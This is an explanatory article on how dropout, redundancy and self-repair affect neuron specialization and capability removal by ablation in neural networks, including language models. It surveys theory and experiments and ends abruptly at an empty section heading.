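# Dropout, redundancy and self-repair as forces against unit specialization in neural networks

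## What specialization, redundancy and self-repair mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the network does something useful, such as recognising handwritten digits or continuing a text, and nobody decides in advance which unit will do what. A unit may come to serve one function and little else, which is called specialization. Several units may also come to carry the same information or be able to do the same job, so that losing one has little effect. This is called redundancy. When a network turns out to be redundant, the first cause to suspect is dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step.

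The difference matters when someone wants to remove an ability from a model. Suppose they delete 50 neurons to stop a language model from writing code. This would work if the ability sat only in those neurons. It could fail if the neurons have copies elsewhere, if the ability is spread across thousands of neurons that also do other work, or if other parts of the network take over after the deletion. Each problem calls for a different remedy, but people use the word "redundancy" for all of them.

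### Units and ablation

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes input from earlier ones. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier words to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block contains ordinary neurons that process each word's position separately. Heads and MLP blocks all add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel. Every later layer takes its input from it, so removing something in layer 3 can change what a head in layer 20 does. A "unit" is any single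 part that can be switched off, usually a neuron and sometimes an attention head.

The standard way to find out what a unit does is to ablate it, which means running the trained network with the unit's output replaced and seeing what changes. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on the current prompt, 3 on average over many prompts, and 1 on another prompt picked at random. Zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, mean ablation with 3, and resample ablation with 1. The weights don't change, and putting the 4 back restores the network. Pruning, by contrast, permanently deletes units or weights, either to make the network smaller or to remove a capability.

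A unit can look indispensable mainly because of the value that replaces it in an ablation experiment. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which ablation does damage. In deletion, later layers lose information that the unit carried about the prompt. In spoofing, the replacement value itself disrupts later layers, because it resembles the value for some other prompt or creates a combination that never came up in training. To get closer to pure deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, using a task in which the model finishes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as replacement with the mean.

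### Measuring specialization

Specialization is the degree to which a unit matters for one function and not for others. Testing a single function after removing a unit cannot establish it, because a removal that ruins coding might ruin French as well. Li and Subramani compared the effects of removing units across six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they set to zero the units that ranked as important in at least half of 1,000 examples and measured how much accuracy fell. They then measured how much accuracy on the same task fell when they zeroed the sets of units selected for the other five tasks.

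When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it hardly mattered whose set was removed. The gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method for ranking units. When the units were individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Mean ablation gave broadly similar results.

That is decent evidence that specialized neurons exist and that there are far more than 50 of them. The models had between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, and Li and Subramani counted the top tenth as important for any one example. The recurring neurons typically made up only about 4% of that tenth, or around a thousand neurons per example. The rest of the tenth varied from one example to the next. On the name-completion task, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

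### Duplicates, spread-out codes and backups

A toy network with three units illustrates the possible obstacles. The network adds up its units' contributions to a "code" score and writes code whenever the score exceeds one half. In the simplest case, only unit 1 responds to a request for code, with an output of 1, while the other two do unrelated work. Deleting unit 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the network can no longer write code.

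Now let all three units be duplicates, each with an output of 1 when the prompt asks for code. The intact score is 3, and it drops by 1 with each deletion, but the network keeps writing code until the last copy is deleted. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found something close to this in image-recognition networks. If the last hidden layer was wide enough, its neurons tended to split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. Some writers use "redundancy" only for this case, though machine-learning usage is looser. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, defines redundancy as duplication by interchangeable elements and uses "degeneracy" where different elements achieve the same function.

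Two abilities can also be spread across overlapping sets of units. Suppose the toy network handles both code and French. On a prompt that asks for code only, the three units output 1, 1 and 1. On a prompt that asks for code with comments in French, they output 2, 0 and 1. The code score is the sum divided by three, which gives 1 on both prompts. The French score is unit 1 minus unit 2, divided by two, which gives 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. If unit 1 is deleted, the code score on the first prompt drops to two thirds and the network still writes code. On the second prompt, the code score drops to one third and the French score to 0, so both abilities fail. Deleting unit 3 instead leaves the code score at two thirds on both prompts, and neither ability is lost. No single deletion removes code in general while sparing French.

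There is plenty of evidence that real networks spread information across many neurons. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) reports that in 2023 Nanda and colleagues found what they called diffuse redundancy, where a random sample of a middle layer's neurons does nearly as well on later tasks as the whole layer. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) measured surplus capacity in small networks and compared it with how much pruning could remove. Pruning failed to remove much of the surplus in the wider networks, apparently because the surplus lay in directions that mix parameters from all the hidden units. A network can therefore have a lot of surplus capacity even when it needs every neuron.

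In a backup arrangement, unit 1 outputs 1 on a request for code, and unit 2, in a later layer, outputs the request signal minus unit 1's output. In the intact network, unit 2 therefore outputs 1 − 1 = 0. Deleting unit 1 changes unit 2's output to 1 − 0 = 1, so the score stays at 1. Deleting only unit 2 also leaves the score at 1. An experimenter who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, and only deleting both shows that code depends on them. Recordings of normal activity would not reveal the backup, because unit 2 outputs 0 until unit 1 is deleted, whereas duplicate units are active all along.

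Language models contain parts that behave somewhat like unit 2. In self-repair, later components change their behaviour to compensate for an ablation, without retraining (Rushing and Nanda, 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that ablating components one at a time can easily miss these backups. In GPT-2 small, single ablations picked out eight known backup heads only a little better than chance (0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scoring heads by how much more they mattered after the main heads were ablated raised that to 0.94.

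A failed search for a backup does not rule out the other arrangements. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models relied on for the concept of animacy, then used the same method to look for a compact replacement and found almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections.

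### The dropout procedure

Dropout acts only during training. Suppose a layer's four units output 2, 1, 4 and 3 on a training example, and a unit in the next layer adds them to get 10. In this example, the drop rate p, the probability that a given unit is off at a given step, is 0.5. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the modern form of the rule as follows.

1. Decide at random, separately for each unit, whether it is off. Say the second and fourth are.
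2. Set their outputs to zero, which leaves 2, 0, 4, 0.
3. Multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p), here 2. The outputs become 4, 0, 8, 0 and the sum is 12.
4. Compute the error of this thinned network and adjust the weights that took part. The weights of the absent units get no correction from this example.
5. Draw again for the next example. If the first and third units are now off, the same outputs would give 0, 2, 0, 6 and a sum of 8.

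The sum averages 10 over all sixteen possible draws. At test time every unit is on and nothing is rescaled, so the sum is 10 and the next layer receives the same level of input as it did on average in training. With a drop rate of 0.1, the outputs of the remaining units need to be multiplied by only about 1.11.

The original version, described by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, left the surviving units unscaled in training and halved all outgoing weights at test time. The example would then give sums of 6 and 4 in training, which average 5, and a sum of 5 at test. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, note that the two versions are equivalent once the learning rate and starting weights are scaled to match. In the 2014 paper, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so p = 0.8 means light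 dropout.

### Preventing co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues invented dropout to improve performance on new data. A large network trained on few examples tends to overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the training set and does worse on other data. They attributed this partly to co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in the presence of several particular other units. Ordinary training encourages co-adaptation because it adjusts each weight given what all the other units are currently doing. For example, one unit may overshoot by 3 on certain training images while another comes to subtract 3 on just those images. The errors cancel until a new image activates only one of the two units. Dropout makes this arrangement unreliable during training because either unit may be missing at any step, so each unit has to be of some use in combination with many different sets of other units.

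On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network had been 160 errors. Dropout at a rate of 0.5, together with a cap on each unit's incoming weights, reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

Srivastava and colleagues explained dropout with two analogies. Sexual reproduction keeps breaking up sets of genes that work well together, which favours genes that are useful in many combinations. Ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to succeed than one that needs fifty people to play their parts.

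Neither analogy implies that dropout will fill a network with copies. Srivastava and colleagues called that "a poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to get it through a noisy channel. They expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things. Their direct evidence was a set of pictures from two networks, each with 256 hidden units, trained to reproduce images of digits. Individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but nothing meaningful in the one trained without it. The two networks reproduced the images about equally well.

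Units that each make sense on their own might be easier to find and delete. But if each can contribute without its neighbours, losing a few might matter less. Finding out requires deleting units and measuring the effect, because pictures of features don't show how much the network depends on them.

### From half the units to none

Hinton and colleagues used a drop rate of 0.5 for hidden units throughout, having found that more extreme values tended to do worse. Language models soon used much lower rates. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, used 0.1 for its base model. (A later history gives 0.3 for the original Transformer, which does not match the base model.) Google's *BERT* (2018) used 0.1 on all layers, and so did the baseline T5 model in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) wherever it applied dropout.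 For GPT-2, Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2* sets 0.1 as the default in all three places where dropout applies. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, observe that no dropout is reported for recent open models such as LLaMA, and Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, writes that most models after GPT-2 no longer use it.

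Large language models probably leave out dropout because they usually go through their training text only once and so have little chance to overfit, though Raschka offers this as an assumption. BERT, by contrast, went through its text about 40 times. T5 doesn't fit this explanation well, since its baseline never repeated any data in pretraining but still used dropout, perhaps from habit. Direct comparisons favour leaving dropout out. Liu and colleagues got better language models without it in single-pass training, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports the same for a small LSTM, an older type of network, whose best loss on held-out text was 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it (lower is better).

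Dropout still has some uses. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for when good text is scarce and a model must train on it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues turned it on when they fine-tuned their BERT models for particular tasks. A developer who doesn't mention dropout may also have used it without reporting it.

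Even so, redundancy in current language models cannot simply be attributed to dropout. The duplicate neurons that Doimo and colleagues found appeared only when training included some form of regularization, a group of methods for reducing overfitting, of which dropout is only one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) were surprised to observe self-repair in language models trained without dropout, where one attention layer compensated for the loss of another.

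## What theory says dropout rewards

Dropout adds noise during training, and training favours the arrangement of weights least affected by that noise. In a simple enough network, this arrangement can be worked out exactly. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) did this in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* for a linear network with one hidden layer, in which every unit outputs a plain weighted sum of its inputs. They found that dropout favours many units of limited influence over a few important ones. Whether this works against specialization depends on how many units there are and how strong the functions are.

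### The penalty on concentrated contributions

Each hidden unit has a list of incoming weights, v, and a list of outgoing weights, u. On an input x, the unit computes the weighted sum v·x and adds u times this sum to the network's output. Dropout at rate p multiplies this contribution by 0 or 1/(1 − p). The average output stays the same, but the multiplier has variance p/(1 − p), which Mianjy and colleagues call λ. At a drop rate of 0.5, λ is 1, and at a drop rate of 0.1, it is about 0.11.

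Training minimizes the average squared error, which equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance around that average. Dropout switches units off independently, so their variances simply add up. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, a unit contributes a variance of λ‖u‖²‖v‖², where ‖u‖ is the length of u as a vector. Training with dropout therefore amounts to minimizing

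ordinary squared error + λ × (sum over hidden units of ‖u‖²‖v‖²).

Because the penalty squares each contribution, it is larger for one large contribution than for several small ones with the same total. In a network with one input and one output that only has to copy its input, the units' contributions must sum to 1. If one unit contributes all of it, the penalty is λ. If r units contribute 1/r each, the penalty is r × λ/r², or λ/r, so spreading the contribution over ten units cuts the penalty to a tenth.

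Listing the cases at a drop rate of 0.5 and an input of 1 gives the same result. A single unit outputs either 0 or 2, so it is always off by 1. Two units that contribute half each produce a total of 0, 1, 1 or 2 across the four equally likely cases, so they are right half the time. The average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5.

Mianjy and colleagues call a network equalized if ‖u‖‖v‖, the product of the norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, is the same for every hidden unit. They proved that any function these networks can compute can be computed by an equalized network, and that equalized networks have the lowest penalty for that function. Every optimal network is therefore equalized. If each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are tied to be the same, this holds even for local optima and at any drop rate above zero. In their experiments with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either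 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences in ‖u‖‖v‖ between units shrank steadily towards zero, and did so faster with heavier dropout.

### When specialization survives the penalty

Equalization makes units equally important to the network as a whole, but they can still compute different functions. Suppose a network has two hidden units and must compute two functions, each of which copies one input to its own output with strength 1. If each function has its own unit, the network is already equalized and the penalty is 2λ. The penalty is also 2λ if both functions are mixed evenly across the two units, so it doesn't favor either arrangement and specialization can survive. Deleting one of the specialized units would remove one function and leave the other intact.

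Now let the strengths be 4 and 1, with tied weights. If each function has its own unit, the strong function's unit has a weight of 2 on each side and the weak function's unit has a weight of 1 on each side. The penalty is (2² × 2² + 1² × 1²)λ, or 17λ.

In an equal mixture, both units have a weight of √2 for the strong function. For the weak function, one has a weight of 1/√2 and the other −1/√2. Each unit's squared length is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the penalty is (2.5² + 2.5²)λ, or 12.5λ. The network still computes the same thing. The units' contributions add up to 2 + 2 = 4 for the strong function and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the weak one. Each unit also leaks some of one function's input into the other's output, but the leaks are +1 and −1, so they cancel.

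Apart from changes of sign, this mixture is the only equalized arrangement of two units for these functions, so dropout favours it over specialization. Deleting either unit halves both functions, so no single deletion removes one and leaves the other intact. It also leaves a leak of size 1 from the strong input into the weak output, where only 0.5 of the proper signal remains.

These numbers don't include shrinkage. Dropout also favors accepting some error in exchange for smaller contributions, and Mianjy and colleagues give a formula for how much. In this example, both strengths fall by 2.5p as long as both functions survive. A drop rate of 0.1 leaves strengths of 3.75 and 0.75. At a drop rate of 0.4, the weak function disappears, and at higher rates both units are copies that serve the strong one. Heavy dropout can therefore produce redundancy by eliminating weaker functions.

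The mixing depends on having so few units. With five units, the network can give four to the strong function and one to the weak function, each with a strength of 1. Every unit is then specialized, and the penalty is 5λ (again ignoring shrinkage), the lowest possible for these functions with five units. A layer with 50 units could split them 40 to 10. Mixed arrangements can reach the same minimum, so the penalty doesn't enforce the split, but wide layers have room for it. In the linear theory, dropout penalizes concentrating a strong function in a few units, but it doesn't generally penalize units for serving one function each.

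*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) finds dropout less favourable to specialization in a nonlinear network. It derives equations for how a small "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from a stream of fresh examples. Early in training, each student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally. Without dropout, this state is unstable, and each student unit eventually matches one teacher unit. With dropout, the student's units specialize only if the drop rate is below a critical value. Above that value, the unspecialized state is stable and training stays there.

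This is the most direct theoretical evidence that dropout can prevent specialization. However, Mori and Mignacco derived the threshold for small learning rates and for a student with the same number of units as its teacher. Such a student lacks the spare units that allowed redundancy and specialization to coexist in the linear example.

### Condensation

*Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) extends the variance argument to networks with nonlinear neurons. It considers a fully connected network with one output, trained on squared error, with dropout only in the last hidden layer. Dropout then adds a penalty proportional to λ and to the sum, over all training examples, of the squared contribution each neuron in that layer makes to the output. This penalty favours neurons whose contributions agree.

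For example, suppose two neurons must jointly produce 2 on one training example and 4 on another. If one contributes 2 and 1 while the other contributes 0 and 3, their squared contributions sum to 14. If both contribute 1 and 2, the sum is 10. Any part of one neuron's contribution that another cancels increases the penalty without improving the fit.

Zhang and Xu used this kind of example to explain why neurons become aligned. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a ReLU neuron with one input and a bias (a constant added to the sum) is active on both examples, the ratio of its two outputs fixes the ratio of its weight to its bias. Two such neurons with the same output ratio therefore have input weights that point in the same direction. Condensation is the gathering of many neurons around a few such directions.

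They proved a more general version for ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs that fit their training data perfectly. Each neuron adds one bend to the network's output curve. Suppose two neurons face the same way but bend at different places between the same two neighbouring training points, away from the ends of the data. A tiny change to the weights can then lower the penalty without worsening the fit. The same is true if the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require. With just one training example, however, dropout produced no condensation.

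In their experiments, condensation also appeared outside the conditions of the proof. They trained networks of 1,000 tanh neurons (whose output levels off at −1 and 1) to fit a simple curve, choosing starting weights for which ordinary training barely changes the neurons' directions. Without dropout, the weights stayed close to where they started. With a drop rate of 0.1, the weights that didn't shrink to nothing gathered around a few directions. Training ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with a drop rate of 0.5 also led to fewer distinct directions in the layers they examined.

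Two further tests make it more likely that the penalty was responsible. Training on very small batches of data, which adds a different kind of noise, caused no significant condensation. Adding the penalty directly, without dropout, did cause condensation when Zhang and Xu started from a network that ordinary training had already fitted to the data.

Condensation makes a wide network behave like a narrow one. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) points out that ReLU neurons with the same input direction can be merged into one without changing what the network computes. If 100 such neurons contribute equally, deleting one removes only 1% of their joint contribution, but comparing input weights would be enough to find all 100 and delete them together. So condensation protects a function against the loss of a few neurons but may make it easier to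 remove on purpose.

The copies can be inexact. Mori and Mignacco found that when two student units learned from a single teacher unit, dropout made the random parts of their weights less alike. Each unit matched the teacher less closely than without dropout, but their errors cancelled more and the network performed better. Doimo and colleagues found similar groups of noisy duplicates in image networks.

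Condensation also occurs without dropout when the starting weights are very small. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero, can produce it from large starting weights. The paper's network of 200 ReLU neurons fitted its four training points within about 450 passes through the data, but the neurons took tens of thousands more passes to form tight groups. Finding near-copies in a model therefore doesn't show that its developers used dropout.

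### Dropout can also reward co-adaptation

Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, found a simple task where dropout arguably encourages units to depend on each other, the opposite of its effect in the results discussed so far. The inputs are either all ones or all zeros, and the network must output 1 or 0 to match. Without dropout, adding up the inputs with equal positive weights would solve this perfectly. But Helmbold and Long applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 to the inputs as well as to the hidden units, so the sum varies with the number of inputs that survive.

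Negative weights can remove most of this variation. Helmbold and Long constructed blocks of hidden ReLU units in which each unit responds to one input but is suppressed by all the inputs before it in a fixed order:

1. If input 1 is present, unit 1 is active and input 1 suppresses all the other units.
2. If input 1 is missing but input 2 is present, only unit 2 is active.
3. If inputs 1 and 2 are both missing, unit 3 takes over, and so on.

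If at least one input survives, exactly one unit in the block is active, so the block's total output doesn't depend on how many inputs survive. The hidden units can also drop out, so the network contains many copies of the block and adds up their outputs.

With 64 inputs and a wide enough network, this design brings the average squared error under dropout close to zero. Helmbold and Long proved that no network without negative weights can get below 1/2304. The optimal network must therefore use negative weights, even though the answer never decreases when an input increases. With two inputs, the design approaches an error of 0.1, while networks without negative weights can't get below 0.125.

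They say this use of negative weights is "arguably" co-adaptation. A unit in such a block is useful only because the other units cover the cases in which it is silent. The proof shows only that optimal networks contain at least one negative weight, not that they contain these blocks. Still, it weakens the idea that dropout always makes units more independent.

The blocks also resemble the backup arrangement described earlier. When all the inputs are present, only unit 1 is active, and unit 2 becomes active only when input 1 is missing. If the inputs were units in an earlier layer, ablating one of them would look like self-repair. Dropout can therefore favour backups in principle, though this doesn't explain self-repair in models trained without dropout.

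### Dropout as noise in a code

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats dropout as a problem of sending a message through a noisy channel. Let C be a layer's capacity, the most information it can pass on when nothing is dropped. If a network fills that capacity and has no redundancy, each dropout layer erases a fraction p of the information that reaches it, so about C(1 − p)^N remains after N dropout layers.

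An error-correcting code instead reserves some capacity for redundancy, so later layers can reconstruct what dropout erased. About C(1 − p) then gets through, regardless of the number of layers. With a drop rate of 0.1 and ten dropout layers, the code without redundancy keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of C, while the error-correcting code keeps about 90%. With only one dropout layer, both keep 90%, so the advantage comes entirely from depth.

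A layer can protect information against dropout without copying it. Suppose a layer needs to pass on the numbers 3 and 5, and uses three units that output 3, 5 and their sum, 8. If the second unit drops out, a later layer can recover its value as 8 − 3. Any one of the three units can drop out without either number being lost, whereas copying both numbers would take four units to give the same protection. Srivastava and colleagues had this kind of efficiency in mind when they argued against copying. But it makes the units less specialized, because the third carries information about both numbers. Marshall and Kirchner therefore expect dropout to discourage codes in which each neuron represents one thing.

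This is compatible with the linear theory, where simple copies can be optimal, because the two make different assumptions about what later layers can do. In the network that Mianjy and colleagues studied, the output layer adds up its inputs using fixed weights, so it can't adjust to a missing unit. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) considers a decoder that finds the best reconstruction from whichever units survive. It conjectures that, in this case, the best units have weight vectors spread evenly, with every pair overlapping equally little. In a test with 150 units encoding signals of 75 numbers, reducing the reconstruction error also reduced the largest overlap between units, and vice versa, but training never reached the ideal arrangement.

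The coding argument depends on strong assumptions. Marshall and Kirchner's theorem covers one dropout layer with independent neurons whose outputs are very precise numbers. Under these conditions, an output of exactly 0 almost always means that the neuron was dropped. But ReLU neurons often output exactly 0 even when they aren't dropped, so a dropped neuron is often indistinguishable from an inactive one in a later layer's input. The figure for ten layers also assumes that each layer can decode and re-encode the message. And capacity is an upper limit, which training may not reach.

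Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve information despite dropout, then estimated how much information about the input remained at each layer. This information decayed exponentially in a random network used for comparison but not in the trained network, so the trained network had learned some form of error correction.

They also trained image autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, at several drop rates. For each layer, they recorded the neurons' activity on many images and split it into independent patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each explained. The more steeply the explained variation falls along this list, the fewer of its possible patterns the layer uses, which they take as a sign of redundancy.

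Higher drop rates generally gave steeper declines. When Marshall and Kirchner compared a lower and a higher rate in detail, the early layers declined smoothly in both networks. The middle and late layers declined in a more step-like way, with a group of strong patterns followed by a sharp drop, and the step was more pronounced at the higher rate. An ideal linear error-correcting code would give a perfectly sharp step. The networks' steps were less sharp, and Marshall and Kirchner did not identify the code the networks used.

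A steep decline could also have a less interesting cause, because the linear theory predicts that heavy dropout eliminates weaker functions, which would reduce the number of patterns too. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, using a different measure. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into candidate features, and computed an effective number of features from how evenly the activity was divided among them. Four equally used features count as four, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, the count is close to one.

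Dropout systematically lowered this number. Bereska and colleagues interpret dropout as a limit on capacity that reduces superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. The drop fits the coding account, since redundancy takes up room that other features could have used, but it would also fit a network that had lost some of its weaker features. Neither measure shows how much deleting particular neurons impairs a function.

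### What the models leave out

The exact penalty formula depends on linear units and squared error. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the theory to linear networks with many layers, but leaves open the cases of nonlinear neurons and popular classification losses. Zhang and Xu partly addressed the nonlinear case, for dropout in one layer with squared error. Language models, which learn to predict the next word from many possibilities, have many nonlinear layers and use a different loss.

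In the linear theory, the dropout penalty is never negative and never depends on the target, but neither property is guaranteed with several nonlinear layers, even with squared error. Helmbold and Long give an example with two inputs, 1 and −1, two hidden ReLU units, all weights equal to 1 and a target of 8. The inputs cancel, so the intact network outputs 0 and its squared error is 64. With dropout at a rate of 0.5 on the inputs and hidden units, the −1 is sometimes dropped while the 1 is kept, and the average squared error falls to 54. The "penalty" is therefore −10, and it depends on the target as well as the weights.

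The theories describe dropout that removes hidden units. In Zhang and Xu's own Transformer experiment, which followed the original design, dropout acted on the output of each attention and MLP block and on the representations of the input words. It didn't remove whole attention heads or individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Noise in a block's output may not have the same effect as noise in the units that produced it, and we can't tell from these results how output noise would affect specialization.

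The models also include no penalty for spreading a function over more units, apart from the capacity it uses. If each extra unit added its own penalty, spreading the function further would stop helping at some point. A strength of 4 or 1 is also a poor stand-in for an ability like writing code, which probably involves many simpler functions that also serve other purposes.

Finally, dropout trains a network to cope with random losses, while someone removing a capability chooses what to delete. In the linear example with 50 units, 40 serve the strong function and 10 serve the weak one. Dropping a random tenth of the layer would remove, on average, one of the weak function's units. An experimenter who knew which units served the weak function could eliminate it by deleting all ten.

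## Experiments that train networks with and without dropout

In theory, dropout can produce both redundancy and co-adaptation. Training the same kind of network at different drop rates shows which effect is larger in practice. Researchers who did this mostly found more redundancy, but it is much less clear that dropout made any function harder to remove. Some never deleted a unit, and those who did got results that depended on the task and on how many they deleted.

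### Near-copies in digit-recognition networks

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) studied what makes a network modular, meaning that its units form groups with separate jobs. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with nine runs at each of 30 settings. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. Fourteen settings varied the drop rate from 0.05 to 0.7, nine varied weight decay, and seven varied an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of every weight and tends to push weights to zero. They discarded 21 networks that recognised fewer than 80% of the test digits, which happened only under extremely heavy regularization.

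The researchers expected dropout to make the networks less modular by spreading each function over many units. They also expected weight decay to have very little effect, the L1 penalty to increase modularity, and different measures of modularity to agree. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. The biggest surprise was that dropout increased modularity more than either penalty did.

They measured modularity separately for each hidden layer:

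1. For every pair of units, calculate how similar the two are. Lange and colleagues did this in eight different ways.
2. Search for the division into clusters that best keeps similar units together.
3. Score that division with a number from network science called Q.

Q is the share of the layer's total similarity that falls within clusters, minus the share expected by chance. The chance share is each cluster's share of the total similarity, squared and then summed over all clusters.

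For example, suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between units from different pairs. The similarities add up to 1.2 within pairs and 0.8 between pairs, so 60% of the total falls within clusters. The share expected by chance is 50%, so Q is 0.1. If the similarity within pairs rises to 0.9 and the similarity between pairs falls to 0.1, Q rises to 0.32, even though there are still two clusters of two units.

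Something like this happened with dropout. Q rose dramatically, especially in the first hidden layer, but the number of clusters barely changed. Lange and colleagues concluded that the units within each cluster had become near-copies, perhaps so that one could supply the information when another dropped out. (Filan and colleagues had already found that dropout makes a network's weights more clustered, which may have the same cause.)

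The conclusion is plausible, but Q alone doesn't establish it. In the four-unit example, Q would rise to 0.36 if the similarity within pairs stayed at 0.6 and the similarity between pairs fell to 0.05, even though no two units would have become more alike. The similarity measures also ignore signs, so two units count as similar if one becomes more active whenever the other becomes less active.

### Specialized groups without specialized units

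Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would spread functions over many units. It may have done so, but within clusters. In that case, a cluster can be specialized even though none of its units is.

Suppose a layer of 64 units consists of four clusters of 16 near-copies, and one cluster detects loops at the top of a digit. Each unit in this cluster responds only to such loops, so it would look highly specialized in recordings of its activity. But deleting one unit removes only a sixteenth of the loop signal, and the network would probably recognize digits as well as before. Since specialization depends on how much a unit matters, each unit is barely specialized. The cluster as a whole is specialized, because deleting all 16 units would remove loop detection and leave the other clusters intact.

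Removing a function from a network like this requires finding the whole cluster. Ablating one unit at a time would miss it, but comparing the units' activity or weights might reveal it, as with condensed neurons.

However, the clusters in the MNIST networks may not have been specialized. Lange and colleagues didn't delete any of them or test whether different clusters served different functions. Untrained networks had about as many clusters as trained ones, so the number of clusters doesn't show that training divided the task into parts.

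The clusters also depended on which of the eight similarity measures was used. Four "upstream" measures are based on how two units' activity varies across images or responds to small changes in the pixels. Four "downstream" measures are based on how the two units affect the network's outputs or how their effects on its error interact. Measures of the same type mostly produced similar clusters, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones.

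Units that respond alike may affect the output differently. One loop detector might raise the score for 8 while another lowers the score for 1, and deleting both would then damage two functions. The effect of dropout on Q was clearest in the upstream measures, so there is better evidence that dropout produces units with similar responses than that it produces units that can replace each other.

### Redundant information and deleted neurons

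Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy more directly and then deleted neurons to see how much the redundancy helped. Their networks had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some learned COPY, which outputs the first of two binary inputs, and others learned XOR, which outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The dropout rate was 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

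The researchers took pairs of neurons in a layer and split the information that each pair carried about the next layer into parts. They used mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For neurons X₁ and X₂ and the next layer Y, their main formulas amount to the following:

- **Redundant information** is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).
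- **Unique information** in a neuron is whatever it carries alone beyond the redundant part.
- **Synergistic information** is I(X₁, X₂; Y), the amount the pair carries together, minus the larger of the two single amounts.

If both neurons carry the same bit, that bit is redundant and there is no synergy. In XOR, neither input alone carries information about the answer, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic.

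Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. In the published 2024 version, the increase was statistically clear (n = 20), and the researchers repeated the experiments with twice as many neurons to check that their results held. In the COPY networks, dropout also reduced the information carried forward from the second input, which the task doesn't need.

The formulas can exaggerate redundancy, though. If two neurons each pass a different bit to the next layer, the formula counts one bit as redundant even though the neurons share no information. Proca and colleagues checked their results with a second formula, but it gives the same answer in this case. The deletion tests are therefore better evidence of whether the extra redundancy was useful.

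The researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by their average synergy with the others, then set their outputs to zero one after another, starting from either the most or the least synergistic. Networks trained with dropout could lose more of their least synergistic neurons without failing than networks trained without it. The COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, even when the most synergistic were removed first. The XOR networks failed quickly when they lost their most synergistic neurons, even with dropout.

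### Why XOR stayed fragile

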